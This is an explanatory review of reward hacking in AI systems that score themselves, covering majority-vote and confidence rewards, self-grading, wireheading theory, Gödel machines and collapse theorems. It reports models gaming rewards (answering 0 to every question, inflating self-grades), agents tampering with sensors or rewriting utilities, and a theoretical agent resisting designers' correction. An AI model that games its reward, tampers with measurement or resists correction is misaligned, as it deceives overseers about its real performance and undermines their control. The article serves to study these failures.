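# Reward hacking in self-improving AI systems that generate their own objectives

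## What it means for a system to score itself

Reward hacking is behaviour that raises an AI system's score without achieving what the system's designers wanted. In familiar examples, the score comes from outside the system, as with points in a video game, but a growing number of systems now improve by maximising a score they produce themselves. A language model may earn reward for being confident, for giving the same answer repeatedly, or for a grade it gave its own work. Other systems write their own exercises or edit the code that records their results. Such a score can rise because the system has got better at its task or because it has learned an easier way to raise the score, and the score alone is not enough to tell which has happened.

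### Reward, policy and goal

Most of these systems learn by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to a numerical score. Sutton and Barto (2018) set out the standard vocabulary in *Reinforcement Learning*. The learner is the agent, and everything it interacts with is the environment. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number, the reward. The agent picks its actions according to a rule called the policy. The policy is now usually a neural network, and training changes the network so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. The agent maximises the total reward over time, not just the next reward. For a task that ends at step T, the total after step t is R(t+1) + R(t+2) + … + R(T). When a language model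 does mathematics, there is only one step. The state is the question, the action is the written answer, and the reward is 1 if the final answer matches the known solution and 0 otherwise.

The designers' intended goal affects this arithmetic only through the reward they choose. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in the same textbook uses chess to show how that choice can go wrong. If a designer rewards a program for taking the opponent's pieces as well as for winning, the program may take pieces and lose the game. Captured pieces are a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for the intended goal.

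The standard real case of reward hacking comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people understand the aim as finishing quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI trained an agent on those points, and Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the result in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The boat found an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a large circle and repeatedly knocked over the same three targets, timing its movement to when they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but its average score was still 20 percent higher than that of human players.

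The game's rules produced the score correctly and the agent could not alter them, so the reward was external. The fault was in the assumption, which Clark and Amodei acknowledge, that points would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race.

Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, give the original wording, which says that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". It is popularly restated as a measure ceasing to be a good measure once it becomes a target. For machine learning, the important word is "pressure". A metric can guide improvement for a while, and Manheim and Garrabrant focus on the stage when optimising it further does no good or does harm. Someone who checks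 the metric only early on may find nothing wrong with it.

In *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* (2022), Joar Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the expected proxy score while lowering the expected true score. They proved that if the agent may adopt any policy, including those that act at random with any probabilities, a proxy can be unhackable only if one of the two scores is the same for every policy. The theorem shows that a harmful change of policy exists in all other cases, but not that training will find it. They also showed that for some restricted sets of policies, non-trivial unhackable pairs always exist.

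### Five ways to produce a score from inside

The oldest approach in reinforcement learning rewards novelty or surprise. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a version in the early 1990s, as Barto, Singh and Lewis recount in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*. The agent has a component that predicts what will happen next, and the agent receives a reward when that component's errors shrink. Once the component has mastered part of the environment, its errors there stop shrinking, so the agent receives no more reward and moves on to experiences from which it can still learn.

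A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token it might write. Developers can turn these probabilities into a confidence reward, for example by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lists five formulas of this kind. It also describes rewards for agreement. The most common is the majority-vote reward, in which the model answers the same question many times and each answer gets 1 if it matches the most frequent answer and 0 otherwise. If 20 of 32 answers are "7", those 20 get 1 and the other 12 get 0, whether or not 7 is right. Both kinds of reward rest on the assumption that confident or consistent answers tend to be correct, which is often true in mathematics.

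In self-grading, a model scores its own responses. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which one model writes several responses, scores them, and trains on pairs that set its highest-scoring response against its lowest. This works for essays and advice, where there is no single right answer to vote on. However, if the criteria are ambiguous or the judge is biased, superficial compliance may earn a high score, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

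Some systems also set their own tasks, typically with one model, the proposer, writing problems and another, the solver, answering them. In R-Zero, described by He and colleagues, the proposer earns most when the solver is about 50 percent confident, so that the problems are neither too easy nor too hard. The solver earns a majority-vote reward, so both rewards are internal. Absolute Zero, which sets itself programming tasks, runs code to check its solutions. As Ren and colleagues put it, the agent there may choose what to try, but the environment determines whether the attempt succeeds.

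The last source of a score is a record, such as a log of test results. An AI agent built on a language model consists of the model and a scaffold, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and control code around it. Ren and colleagues survey systems that rewrite their scaffold and keep the changes. Such a system uses measured scores to decide which new versions to keep. If it can edit the code that runs the tests or writes the log, it can raise the recorded score through those edits as well as through real improvement.

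### A matter of degree

Systems that score themselves still depend on people, who wrote the formula for each of the rewards above, chose the starting model and often supplied the questions. Yang and colleagues sort training methods into five levels according to how much people must still provide during learning. At the first level, a person supplies an answer or a judgement for every training example. At the second, a reusable judge applies human criteria to many examples. At the third, rewards come from confidence, agreement, stored references or events in an environment. At the fourth, systems also generate their own tasks. The fifth is an idealised loop in which the model, its rewards and its tasks all develop together, while people set the overall intent and the safety limits and carry out independent checks. The levels can overlap, since an automatic check may use an answer that an expert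 wrote. Yang and colleagues also say that a system's level does not indicate how reliable it is.

The physical location of the reward computation doesn't determine whether a system scores itself, because all reward signals arise inside the agent, as Barto and colleagues point out. In an animal, the brain generates them, and the reward from food depends on hunger as well as on the food. Sutton and Barto count whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment, and they always include the computation of reward because it defines the task. This convention is hard to apply to self-scoring systems. In a majority-vote scheme, for example, the policy cannot rewrite the reward formula, but it produces all the votes that the formula counts.

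Reward hacking depends on whether the system can raise its score without doing the work. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a case in which Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, was trained on science questions with a majority-vote reward. By training step 846, it was answering 0 to quite different questions. Asked how to prepare a sucrose solution of a given concentration, it calculated the correct amount, 68.4 grams, and then gave 0 as its final answer. Asked for the top speed of a wheel slowed by friction, it derived the right expression and again answered 0. The model could still do the chemistry, but it received the full reward of 1.0 because all its sampled answers agreed. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) explains that a policy that produces the same response to every question earns the highest reward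 this formula allows.

### Wireheading and acquired goals

In the sucrose example, the votes were unanimous and the program counted them correctly, so nothing interfered with the measurement. Wireheading is reward hacking by altering the measurement itself, for instance by overwriting the file that holds the results. Theorists have analysed agents that can do this, and some self-modifying programs have done something close to it. Wireheading needs a different fix from the boat's, which was a better measure. If a system can edit its own log, a better measure does not help until someone moves the log out of its reach.

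*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language model evaluation, warns against combining different mechanisms into a single rate of reward hacking. It cites a tool-use benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes at a rate of 0.6 percent, compared with 13.9 percent for R1-Zero, a variant trained with reinforcement learning. The gap is suggestive, but it comes from one model family under one protocol. To interpret such a figure, a reader needs to know whether the models could inspect the tests or the scoring code, how many independent runs there were, who decided what counted as an exploit, and whether the behaviour persisted after the testers closed the loophole.

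Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, but this does not establish that the network represents the reward at all, let alone that it has the score as its goal or would seek reward in a new setting. A model that answers 0 to everything may have learned only a habit of answering 0. Another network could learn, as a by-product of training, a general tendency to work out what the scoring process will accept and to supply it. The two could have identical training curves but would behave differently if the scoring rule changed, so evidence for the general tendency has to come from tests that change the rule or the network's information about it.

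### Why developers use internal rewards

The simplest reason to have a system score itself is that external scoring takes money and work. Yang and colleagues note that even when a computer does the marking, every new task still needs an answer, a test or a preference to mark against. Experts are expensive, model outputs keep getting longer, and open-ended tasks may have several good answers. The more ambitious reason is that people may be unable to judge the answers. Shafayat and colleagues argue that superhuman performance will require training on problems where humans do not know the correct solution and so cannot provide feedback.

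Internal rewards also work, at least for a time. Shafayat and colleagues trained a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on three problem sets with majority votes as the only reward. At its peak, the trained model was roughly twice as accurate as the starting model on competition problems outside the training data. For two of the three training sets, its peak accuracy essentially matched that of a model trained with the correct answers.

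Another way to avoid human marking is to use a verifier, a procedure outside the model that tests whether an answer is right. The proof checker Lean, for example, can check in seconds a proof that may have taken years to find. He and his colleagues consider such external rewards more promising in the long run, because a compiler's checks do not become less reliable as the model improves. That seems right where a good verifier exists. But no compiler can check an essay, and a program's tests may be incomplete, in which case a model can pass them with a faulty program, the same problem as with the boat.

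### Comparing the score with something outside it

The practical test for reward hacking is to track the internal score alongside an outside score throughout training. He and colleagues did this with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, another small open model, and about 17,000 mathematics problems. One run rewarded answers that matched the correct ones, and another rewarded answers that matched the majority vote. They measured accuracy on three sets of competition problems throughout both runs. The majority-vote run matched or beat the other early in training, but later its accuracy fell while its internal reward kept rising. Shafayat and colleagues found the same divergence in their larger model, where the internal reward jumped at about the time outside accuracy collapsed.

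If both curves rise, the system has probably improved at whatever the outside test measures, but if only the internal curve rises, only the score has improved. A single measurement is not enough, because either research team could have stopped early and reported a success. He and colleagues also tracked how often the internal reward agreed with the reward based on the correct answer, which helps to show when the internal reward stopped tracking correctness.

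The outside score is a proxy too, and it stays informative only if the test is held out, meaning that the system neither sees its items and results nor optimises against them. Shafayat and colleagues recommend using a small set of labelled problems to stop training when performance peaks. This keeps the gains but reintroduces some labels, and accuracy on those problems then slightly overstates the system's performance. A held-out test also needs trustworthy answers, which is a harder problem. Internal rewards are most attractive where no human knows the answer and no verifier exists, which is also where comparing them with an outside score is hardest.

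The evidence on self-scoring systems comes in five kinds, with different strengths. Mathematical theory can establish what a system that maximises a given score would do, under assumptions that real training may not meet. Training experiments record what happened to particular models, mostly small ones, when researchers could check the results against an answer key. Tests on trained models vary the scoring rule, or what the model has learned about it, to find out what the model pursues. Case reports of self-modifying programs can prove that a behaviour occurs but can't show how common it is. Audits check claimed improvements against tests that the system did not help produce.

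## Theory: agents that can alter their own observations or values

Theorists studied wireheading long before language models were trained on their own grades. They describe an agent by its utility function, a rule that assigns a number, usually between 0 and 1, to each possible history of actions and observations. They assume that the agent maximises this number well, and work out what it would do if it could change its own inputs, goals or code. Reinforcement learning is the special case in which the number is just the latest reward.

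### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. No computer can run it, but theorists use it to study what a perfect maximiser would do.

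Ring and Orseau added a delusion box to this model, meaning any mechanism that lets an agent change its observations before it receives them. Each action now consists of an ordinary move in the world and a short program for the box. The box applies the program to each observation the world produces, and the agent receives the result. At the start, the program leaves observations unchanged.

They compared four agents that differ in what they maximise. A reinforcement-learning agent maximises the reward contained in its observations. A goal-seeking agent gets a single score of 1 when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and that score is worth more the sooner it comes. A prediction-seeking agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. A knowledge-seeking agent scores higher the more candidate explanations of the world its observations have ruled out. The prediction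 and knowledge scores are purely internal rewards, since they depend on the agent's own forecasts.

The reinforcement-learning agent can program the box to report a reward of 1 forever. It holds back only while it doubts that the box exists. Let p be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and let m be the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least p. Not using it is worth at most pm + (1 − p), which assumes full reward if there is no box. Using the box is therefore better once p exceeds 1/(2 − m). An agent that expects 0.7 without using the box will use it by the time it is about 77 percent sure that the box exists, and one that expects 0.2 will use it by about 56 percent.

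The goal-seeking agent uses the delusion box to show itself the shortest series of observations that counts as success, if this is quicker than actually succeeding. The prediction-seeking agent uses it to produce observations so regular that it always predicts them correctly. Only the knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to leave the box alone, because observations it produces itself cannot rule out any explanation of the outside world. Ring and Orseau claim only that an optimal knowledge-seeking agent will not use the box consistently. They call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", not theorems.

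A knowledge reward can be unsafe in other ways even if it leads an agent to resist the box. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, simulated three simplified knowledge-seeking agents in a grid maze. Two of them fixated on a source of random noise, which stays unpredictable forever, and did not explore the maze.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment overwrite the agent's code. Once the box supplies a reward of 1 at every step, the reinforcement-learning agent can lose reward only by losing control of the box. In a simple case, where the code can change only into a program that sets the box to 0, they argued that the optimal agent behaves exactly like one whose only task is to keep its code intact. This agent can still receive information about threats because it has to falsify only its reward, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents must replace their observations of the world.

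### A utility defined over the world

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, traced the problem to defining utility over observations. He proposed that the agent instead learn a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then compute utility from the state of the world as the model represents it. Hibbard compared the agent to a dog owner who cares how the dogs are doing even when they are out of sight. The owner judges this from a mental picture of the house, and has a reason to avoid anything that would make the picture wrong.

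In a toy example, an agent can directly observe a switch that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random. At each step the agent guesses the next value and earns 1 if the guess is correct. An agent that watches the switch is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the remaining one, for an average of (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. The agent can also use a delusion box to overwrite what it sees, but then it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5. Using the box lowers the agent's utility because utility depends on the actual switch, not on what the agent observes.

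Hibbard acknowledges that this is a demonstration on two small examples, not a proof about agents in general. It relies on the world staying partly unpredictable. In a deterministic world, an agent that has learned an accurate model no longer needs to observe, so it loses nothing by looking away. The designer must also describe in advance what the utility function refers to, and the description must match something in a model that the agent has yet to learn. That model must also be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a short note on the proposal, illustrates this with someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, add that the state of the world includes the agent's own sensors, so a carelessly chosen utility function over states could directly assign high value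 to self-delusion.

### Agents that can rewrite their utility

Even a well-chosen utility function does not help if the agent replaces it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models this by letting every action include a choice of the utility function for the next step. Its running example is a chess program that plays through a text interface. Because of a bug, the interface also accepts a command that sets the program's utility to a constant 1. Whether the program issues the command depends on how it evaluates the future, and the paper defines three ways to do this.

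A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that point. An ignorant agent scores the future by its current utility function and assumes that modifying itself won't change how it acts. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but it predicts how modifying itself will change its later actions.

Suppose an agent earns 0.7 per step and can rewrite its utility function to return a constant 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward one step later counts for 0.9 as much, so a steady reward of x is worth x/(1 − 0.9) = 10x in total. After the rewrite, every action scores the same, so the agent has no incentive to continue its task. Suppose its later actions would be worth only 0.2 per step by the old utility function.

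| Agent | Value of keeping the utility | Value of rewriting it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 7 | 10 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 7 | 7 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 7 | 0.7 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.5 | Keeps |

The hedonistic agent counts the constant 1 as a gain. The ignorant agent expects to keep earning 0.7 whether or not it rewrites itself, so it may do so by accident. The realistic agent gets 0.7 for the present step, before the change takes effect, and expects 0.2 at each later step.

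Everitt and colleagues proved the general version of each row. For a hedonistic agent, switching to the constant utility is always optimal. For an ignorant agent, self-modification makes no difference to the calculated value. For a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility. Hibbard had proved the weaker result that an agent will not modify itself if it makes changes only for a strict gain. The theorem for realistic agents also covers those that break ties arbitrarily, which may modify themselves, but only harmlessly.

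If the designers give a realistic agent the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct the error. If they meant the utility function to change as the agent learned, the agent may remove its own ability to learn. The theorem also doesn't rule out a delusion box. A realistic chess agent would refuse to set its utility to 1, but it might still alter the chess program to report wins. Everitt and colleagues reserve the term "wireheading" for this second kind of tampering, although the agent alters the measurement in both cases.

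They also assume perfect rationality and an agent that knows which of its actions modify it. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, relaxed the rationality assumption by studying agents that sometimes choose a suboptimal action, have slightly wrong values, have an inaccurate model of the environment, or discount the future wrongly. They showed that the safety result then fails, because self-modification can make performance deteriorate exponentially and an agent that began aligned can gradually become misaligned. Because the losses compound, a system that lost 5 percent of its current performance at each rewrite would have about 8 percent of its original performance left after 50 rewrites.

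### Treating reward as evidence

Both Hibbard's proposal and the realistic agent need someone to write down a good utility. This is hard when the goal is as vague as making humans happy, or when the agent's model is a neural network whose internal states its designers cannot read. Everitt and Hutter therefore keep the reward signal, but in their value reinforcement learning the agent treats reward as evidence about an unknown true utility, which it tries to maximise.

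The change achieves nothing on its own, because an agent that controls its sensor can choose its evidence. Suppose a chess agent considers two candidate utility functions. Losing is worth −1 under the first and +1 under the second, and a neutral position is worth 0 under both. The agent correctly thinks the first is more likely, with probability 2/3 against 1/3. It then considers losing on purpose while fixing its sensor to report a reward of 1. That reward after a loss fits only the second utility function, so the agent predicts that it will become certain of the second, under which losing is worth 1. This is more than the 0 it would get from a neutral position, so the agent loses deliberately.

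Everitt and Hutter's remedy compares two of the agent's forecasts for any state. The first gives the probability that the sensor will report each possible reward, and the second gives the probability of each reward according to the agent's beliefs about the true utility. The two agree when the sensor works. After a loss with a rigged sensor, the first forecast assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1, but the second assigns it only 1/3. The agent may take only "consistency-preserving" actions, which are those for which the two forecasts match in every state that might result. Designers therefore don't have to list which actions count as tampering.

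Under this rule the evidence that the agent expects to see leaves its beliefs about the utility unchanged on average, although the reward that actually arrives can still teach it something. The observed reward then drops out of the calculation, and the value of an action a becomes

V(a) = sum over states s and utilities u of P(s given a) × P(u) × u(s).

In the chess example, losing is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3. The neutral position is worth 0, so the agent no longer loses on purpose.

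Everitt and Hutter also ran a small simulation with 20 states, some of which had faulty sensors. The ordinary reinforcement-learning agent always chose a state whose sensor reported the maximum reward of 3. Under most settings, the constrained agent's permitted actions led only to states with working sensors.

The proof requires several conditions:

- The two forecasts agree wherever the sensor is sound.
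- At least one permitted action exists.
- Sensors do not become corrupted unless the agent deliberately corrupts them.
- The agent takes one action and receives one reward.

The paper left open how to extend the result to a sequence of actions and how forecasts that agree only approximately would affect it. The rule also permits some harmless tampering. For example, a sensor stuck at 0 passes the test in the neutral position, where both utilities give 0.

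For systems that score themselves, agreement between forecasts is the hardest condition to meet. Everitt and Hutter suggest fitting the agent's beliefs about the utility to a few states where the designers are sure the sensor works correctly. Two such states were enough in their simulation. A language model rewarded for agreeing with itself has no equivalent of these states unless someone supplies questions with known answers.

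### When tampering always pays more

A short result by Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, gives conditions under which a maximiser must tamper. They separate the intended reward, which depends on the true state of the world, from the implemented reward, which depends only on observations and is what the agent maximises. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and they make three assumptions:

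- A tampering action exists whose expected implemented reward is 1, whatever the state of the world.
- Every honest action has an expected implemented reward of at most r, where r is less than 1.
- The tampering action is available in every state.

The lemma is that tampering now is better than any honest action now by at least 1 − r, for any discount factor 0 ≤ γ < 1.

To prove it, note that no policy can earn more than 1 a step, so no policy is worth more than 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). An agent that tampers at every step earns exactly this, so tampering now and at every later step is worth 1/(1 − γ). An agent that acts honestly now receives at most r for this step. Whatever it does afterwards is worth at most 1/(1 − γ), and because it comes a step later, the agent counts it as γ/(1 − γ). The advantage of tampering is therefore at least

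1/(1 − γ) − r − γ/(1 − γ) = (1 − γ)/(1 − γ) − r = 1 − r,

which is greater than 0 because r is less than 1.

If r = 0.6 and γ = 0, the agent cares only about the present step, where tampering earns 1 and honesty earns at most 0.6. With the same r and γ = 0.9, tampering first earns 10 in total, and acting honestly first earns at most 0.6 + 9 = 9.6. With γ = 0.99, the totals are 100 and at most 0.6 + 99 = 99.6. The gap is 0.4 each time because the lemma compares a single honest step with a single tampering step and allows the best possible behaviour afterwards. An agent that stayed honest forever would fall much further behind, earning at most 6 in total at γ = 0.9, against 10 for tampering.

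Breaking one of the assumptions can help, but making the agent more patient does not. Suppose that tampering gives a reward of 1 once and the operators then shut the agent down. At γ = 0.9, an agent that can reliably get 0.6 a step honestly would receive a discounted total of 6, compared with 1 from tampering, so it does better by staying honest. The lemma does not apply here because tampering is no longer available in every later state. The lemma also gives tampering no strict advantage on a task where the agent can get the full reward of 1 honestly.

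Self-grading fits the assumptions closely. The model's action consists of an answer and a grade for it, and the grade is the reward. The model can always give itself a grade of 1, even for nonsense, while a model that graded imperfect work accurately would average less than 1. In Africa and Ting's self-grading training runs, grades rose without matching gains in accuracy. The algebra also applies to actions that aren't tampering, as long as they reliably get a reward of 1 where careful work gets less, such as answering 0 to every question under a majority-vote reward.

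### The Gödel machine

One response to these problems is to let a system change itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) works this idea out in full for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. The program begins with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. The searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's initial code, what the designers know about the environment, and the utility function, which is typically the expected sum of future rewards.

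The searcher generates candidate rewrites and proofs about them, looking for a proof that running one of the rewrites now has higher utility than leaving the code unchanged and continuing to search. When it finds one, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the searcher. Continuing to search includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the proof also shows that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal, given the axioms and the initial search method.

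To keep the guarantee, the machine must pass over any improvement that it cannot prove beneficial. A proof may be impossible because, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system capable of arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. A proof may also exist but take more time or memory to find than the machine has.

The machine could rewrite its own utility function, but only if the new one is provably better according to the old. In the chess example it would therefore reject the constant utility, as the realistic agent does. But the proof uses the utility function as written, even where that differs from what the designers intended. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms adds 3 to the total reward whenever two particular input bits both equal 1. Suppose the designers meant those bits to signal a finished job, but a shortcut also sets them. A proof that the shortcut yields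 more reward would be valid, and the machine would rewrite itself to take it. Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine could still use the delusion box. Schmidhuber describes a similar case, in which the task rewards repeating one pleasurable action as fast as possible. The machine may then delete most of its own software, including the proof searcher, because running that software slows it down.

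### From ideal agents to trained networks

For designers, these results imply that if tampering is available and earns more reward than doing the intended task, a policy that tampers will score higher, and better optimisation of the same score can't be expected to remove the tampering. Whether training finds that policy depends on which actions the network takes during training, since a network that never tampers never receives the reward for tampering.

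In one of Aslanides's simulations, an approximate version of AIXI that planned six steps ahead searched a grid for a tile that dispensed reward. Another tile would modify the agent so that everything it perceived gave the maximum reward. The agent explored normally while that tile was more than six steps away, but once it came within range, the agent went straight to it and did nothing useful afterwards. Tests limited to the first part of the maze would not have revealed this behavior. However, this agent planned with an explicit model of its surroundings, whereas a trained network may neither plan nor represent its reward.

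The results on self-modification apply even less directly to ordinary training. Everitt and colleagues point out that standard learning algorithms do not modify themselves in their sense, because the agent follows a fixed learning rule even as its behaviour changes. A network in training does not choose its next update by comparing utilities. The three agents are better models of a program that reads its own code, considers a change and decides whether to keep it.

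This literature's warnings probably apply to real systems better than its guarantees do. A network can learn to inflate its grades without foresight if it sometimes tries a high grade and training reinforces the result. The realistic agent, however, is safe only if it correctly predicts the effects of its own changes, and Tětek and colleagues showed what can happen when it makes mistakes.

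## Theory: why rewarding agreement strengthens existing beliefs

A model trained on majority votes among its own answers can raise its score without planning or tampering. Each round of training makes its most common answer more common, which increases the reward whether or not the answer is right. He et al. worked out how quickly this happens on a single question.

### One round of voting

Suppose a model gives its most common answer to a question with probability p. If training changed that probability to q, the average majority-vote reward would be q. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which here is the model as it stands at the start of the round. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The best new policy shifts probability between the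 majority answer and everything else, and leaves the proportions within each group alone. The quantity to maximise is therefore

q − β [q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))].

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives

ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(p/(1 − p)) = 1/β.

The ratio q/(1 − q) is the odds of the majority answer, so one full round multiplies those odds by e^(1/β). Solving for q gives the formula in the paper:

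q = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

A smaller β allows a bigger jump. Correctness appears nowhere in the formula.

With β = 1, the odds grow by a factor of about 2.72 in each round. If the leading answer starts at 40 percent and the runner-up at 35 percent, three full rounds give the following shares:

| Round | Leading answer | Runner-up | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 35% | 25% |
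| 1 | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| 2 | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| 3 | 93% | 4% | 3% |

If the leading answer is wrong and the runner-up is right, accuracy on this question falls from 35 percent to 4 percent. If the right answer leads instead, accuracy rises from 40 percent to 93 percent. The average reward climbs from about 0.40 to 0.93 in both cases, so someone watching only the reward could not tell whether accuracy had risen or fallen.

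### The convergence theorem

He and colleagues proved that repeated rounds push the share of the majority answer to 1, with the remaining gap eventually shrinking by at least a constant factor each time. The model may still reach that answer by different lines of reasoning, in the same relative proportions as before training, but it stops giving any other answer. The theorem rests on two assumptions:

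- Majority stability: the vote picks the same answer in every round.
- Effective learning: training increases that answer's share in every round.

The effective learning condition is slightly too weak as worded, because a share could rise in every round and still level off at 60 percent. The proof uses a stronger version, in which each round moves at least a fixed fraction of the way to that round's optimum.

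Real training usually makes one small update before taking a new vote, so each round covers only part of that distance. If each round covered a tenth of it, the leading answer in the example would go from 40 percent to 42.4 percent in the first round and would need nearly 40 rounds to reach 93 percent. Smaller updates slow the process but lead to the same end point. To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained a model on four mathematics problems, one at a time, with 1,024 sampled answers per vote. The leading answers started with shares between 7 and 15 percent, and all of them passed 98 percent within 50 steps without losing the lead.

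The result also depends on measuring the penalty from the current policy, which changes every round. If developers measured it from the original model, the odds could never grow by more than a factor of e^(1/β) in total, and the optimum in the example would stay at 64 percent however long training ran. In practice this limit is very loose. Shafayat and colleagues set β to 0.001, which would let the odds grow by a factor of e^1000.

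### Luck in the early votes

Majority stability is the more fragile assumption. *PowerFlow* (2026) proves a similar theorem without it, by replacing each sampled vote with the average over all possible votes. If every answer starts with nonzero probability and one is strictly the most likely, the policy converges to that answer.

Actual votes use a limited number of samples, and with only eight, an answer the model gives 35 percent of the time will often beat one it gives 40 percent of the time. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied questions on which two answers start close together. They showed that chance in the first few votes largely decides which answer takes over, and derived the probability of each outcome from the size of the initial gap and the noise in the votes. In one simulated question with ten options and eight samples per vote, the answer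 that started second won in 30 percent of runs. They counted a question as decided once one answer reached 95 percent. When they kept training language models on 1,792 decided questions, no other answer overtook the winner.

Sampling noise can make a majority vote pick the right answer when the model gives it slightly less often than a wrong one, or miss it when the model gives it slightly more often. Taking more samples reduces this noise but doesn't correct the model's bias. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates these two sources of error for questions with two possible answers. If the model gives the right answer 40 percent of the time, a vote of nine samples picks it about 27 percent of the time. With 500 samples, the paper's bound puts the chance below 0.005 percent.

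### Confidence rewards

He and colleagues argue that rewarding confidence has much the same effect. They write most confidence and agreement rewards in a common form, which compares the model's probabilities with a reference distribution. When the reward is the average log-probability of the tokens in a response, the reference is the response itself, so a more probable response earns more. For a response y of L tokens, the optimum of one round is

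new probability of y ∝ (old probability of y)^(1 + 1/(βL)).

With β = 1 and one-token answers, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. Three answers at 40, 35 and 25 percent become 46, 36 and 18 percent after one round, and 73, 25 and 2 percent after three. The second answer lasts longer than under majority voting because its reward is almost as high as the leading answer's, but it still falls further behind in every round.

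The general argument describes a feedback loop. A response that is already likely gets a higher reward, so training makes it more likely, which keeps its reward higher than that of other responses. He et al. call this a proof sketch, and it assumes that no update makes the most likely response less probable relative to one with a smaller reward. The argument doesn't cover self-certainty, a reward for token probabilities that are far from uniform, because an unlikely response can also score highly on it.

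The sketch includes rewards for low entropy, meaning low uncertainty about each next token, but the same objection seems to apply. If a model assigns 90 percent to one token and 10 percent to another, the entropy is the same whichever token it writes. The argument is therefore convincing for rewards that rank responses by their probability. For other rewards, the evidence comes mainly from training runs.

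### One answer to every question

According to the theorem, the model settles on whichever answer to each question was most common at the start. But the majority-vote reward doesn't require different questions to have different answers, which is why the model in the sucrose example could earn full reward by answering 0 to unrelated questions. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) warns of the same shortcut in mathematics. Always answering 0 earns the maximum reward of 1 per answer, the same as solving every problem correctly. A fixed response that the model gives with probability 1 also earns the maximum log-probability reward, which is 0 because the logarithm of 1 is 0.

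Shafayat and colleagues expect long training to lead to this solution when it is easier to learn than the real task. The single-question theory predicts that each question keeps its own answer, so it can't explain how a model would reach that solution. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) attributes it to parameters that affect many questions at once, such as a general bias toward one numerical value.

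In Ding's basic model there are N questions with two possible answers each, and the score that decides the answer to question i is

z_i = u_i + λv.

Here u_i belongs to question i alone, v is common to all of them, and λ sets how strongly v affects each answer. Training divides its effort among the questions, so each u_i receives only 1/N of it, while v collects a push from every question. If half the questions lean each way, the pushes on v cancel. However, a chance imbalance in v will grow while the questions are undecided, which for votes of three means while the leading answers are below about 79 percent. Once the questions have become more certain than that, the imbalance shrinks. With more questions, each one takes longer to become certain, which gives the imbalance more time to grow. The critical number of questions is roughly

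N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²G),

where δ is the size of the initial imbalance and G is smaller for models that start out more confident. If the leading answers start at 62 percent, G is about 0.51. With δ = 0.01 and λ = 0.2, the critical number is about 224, and halving λ raises it to about 896. Above that number, every question ends up with the same answer.

Ding also trained a small neural network on its own votes. Removing the shared direction prevented the collapse, and restoring it made the collapse happen again. The theory's predictions ranked runs by risk fairly well but underestimated how often they collapsed.

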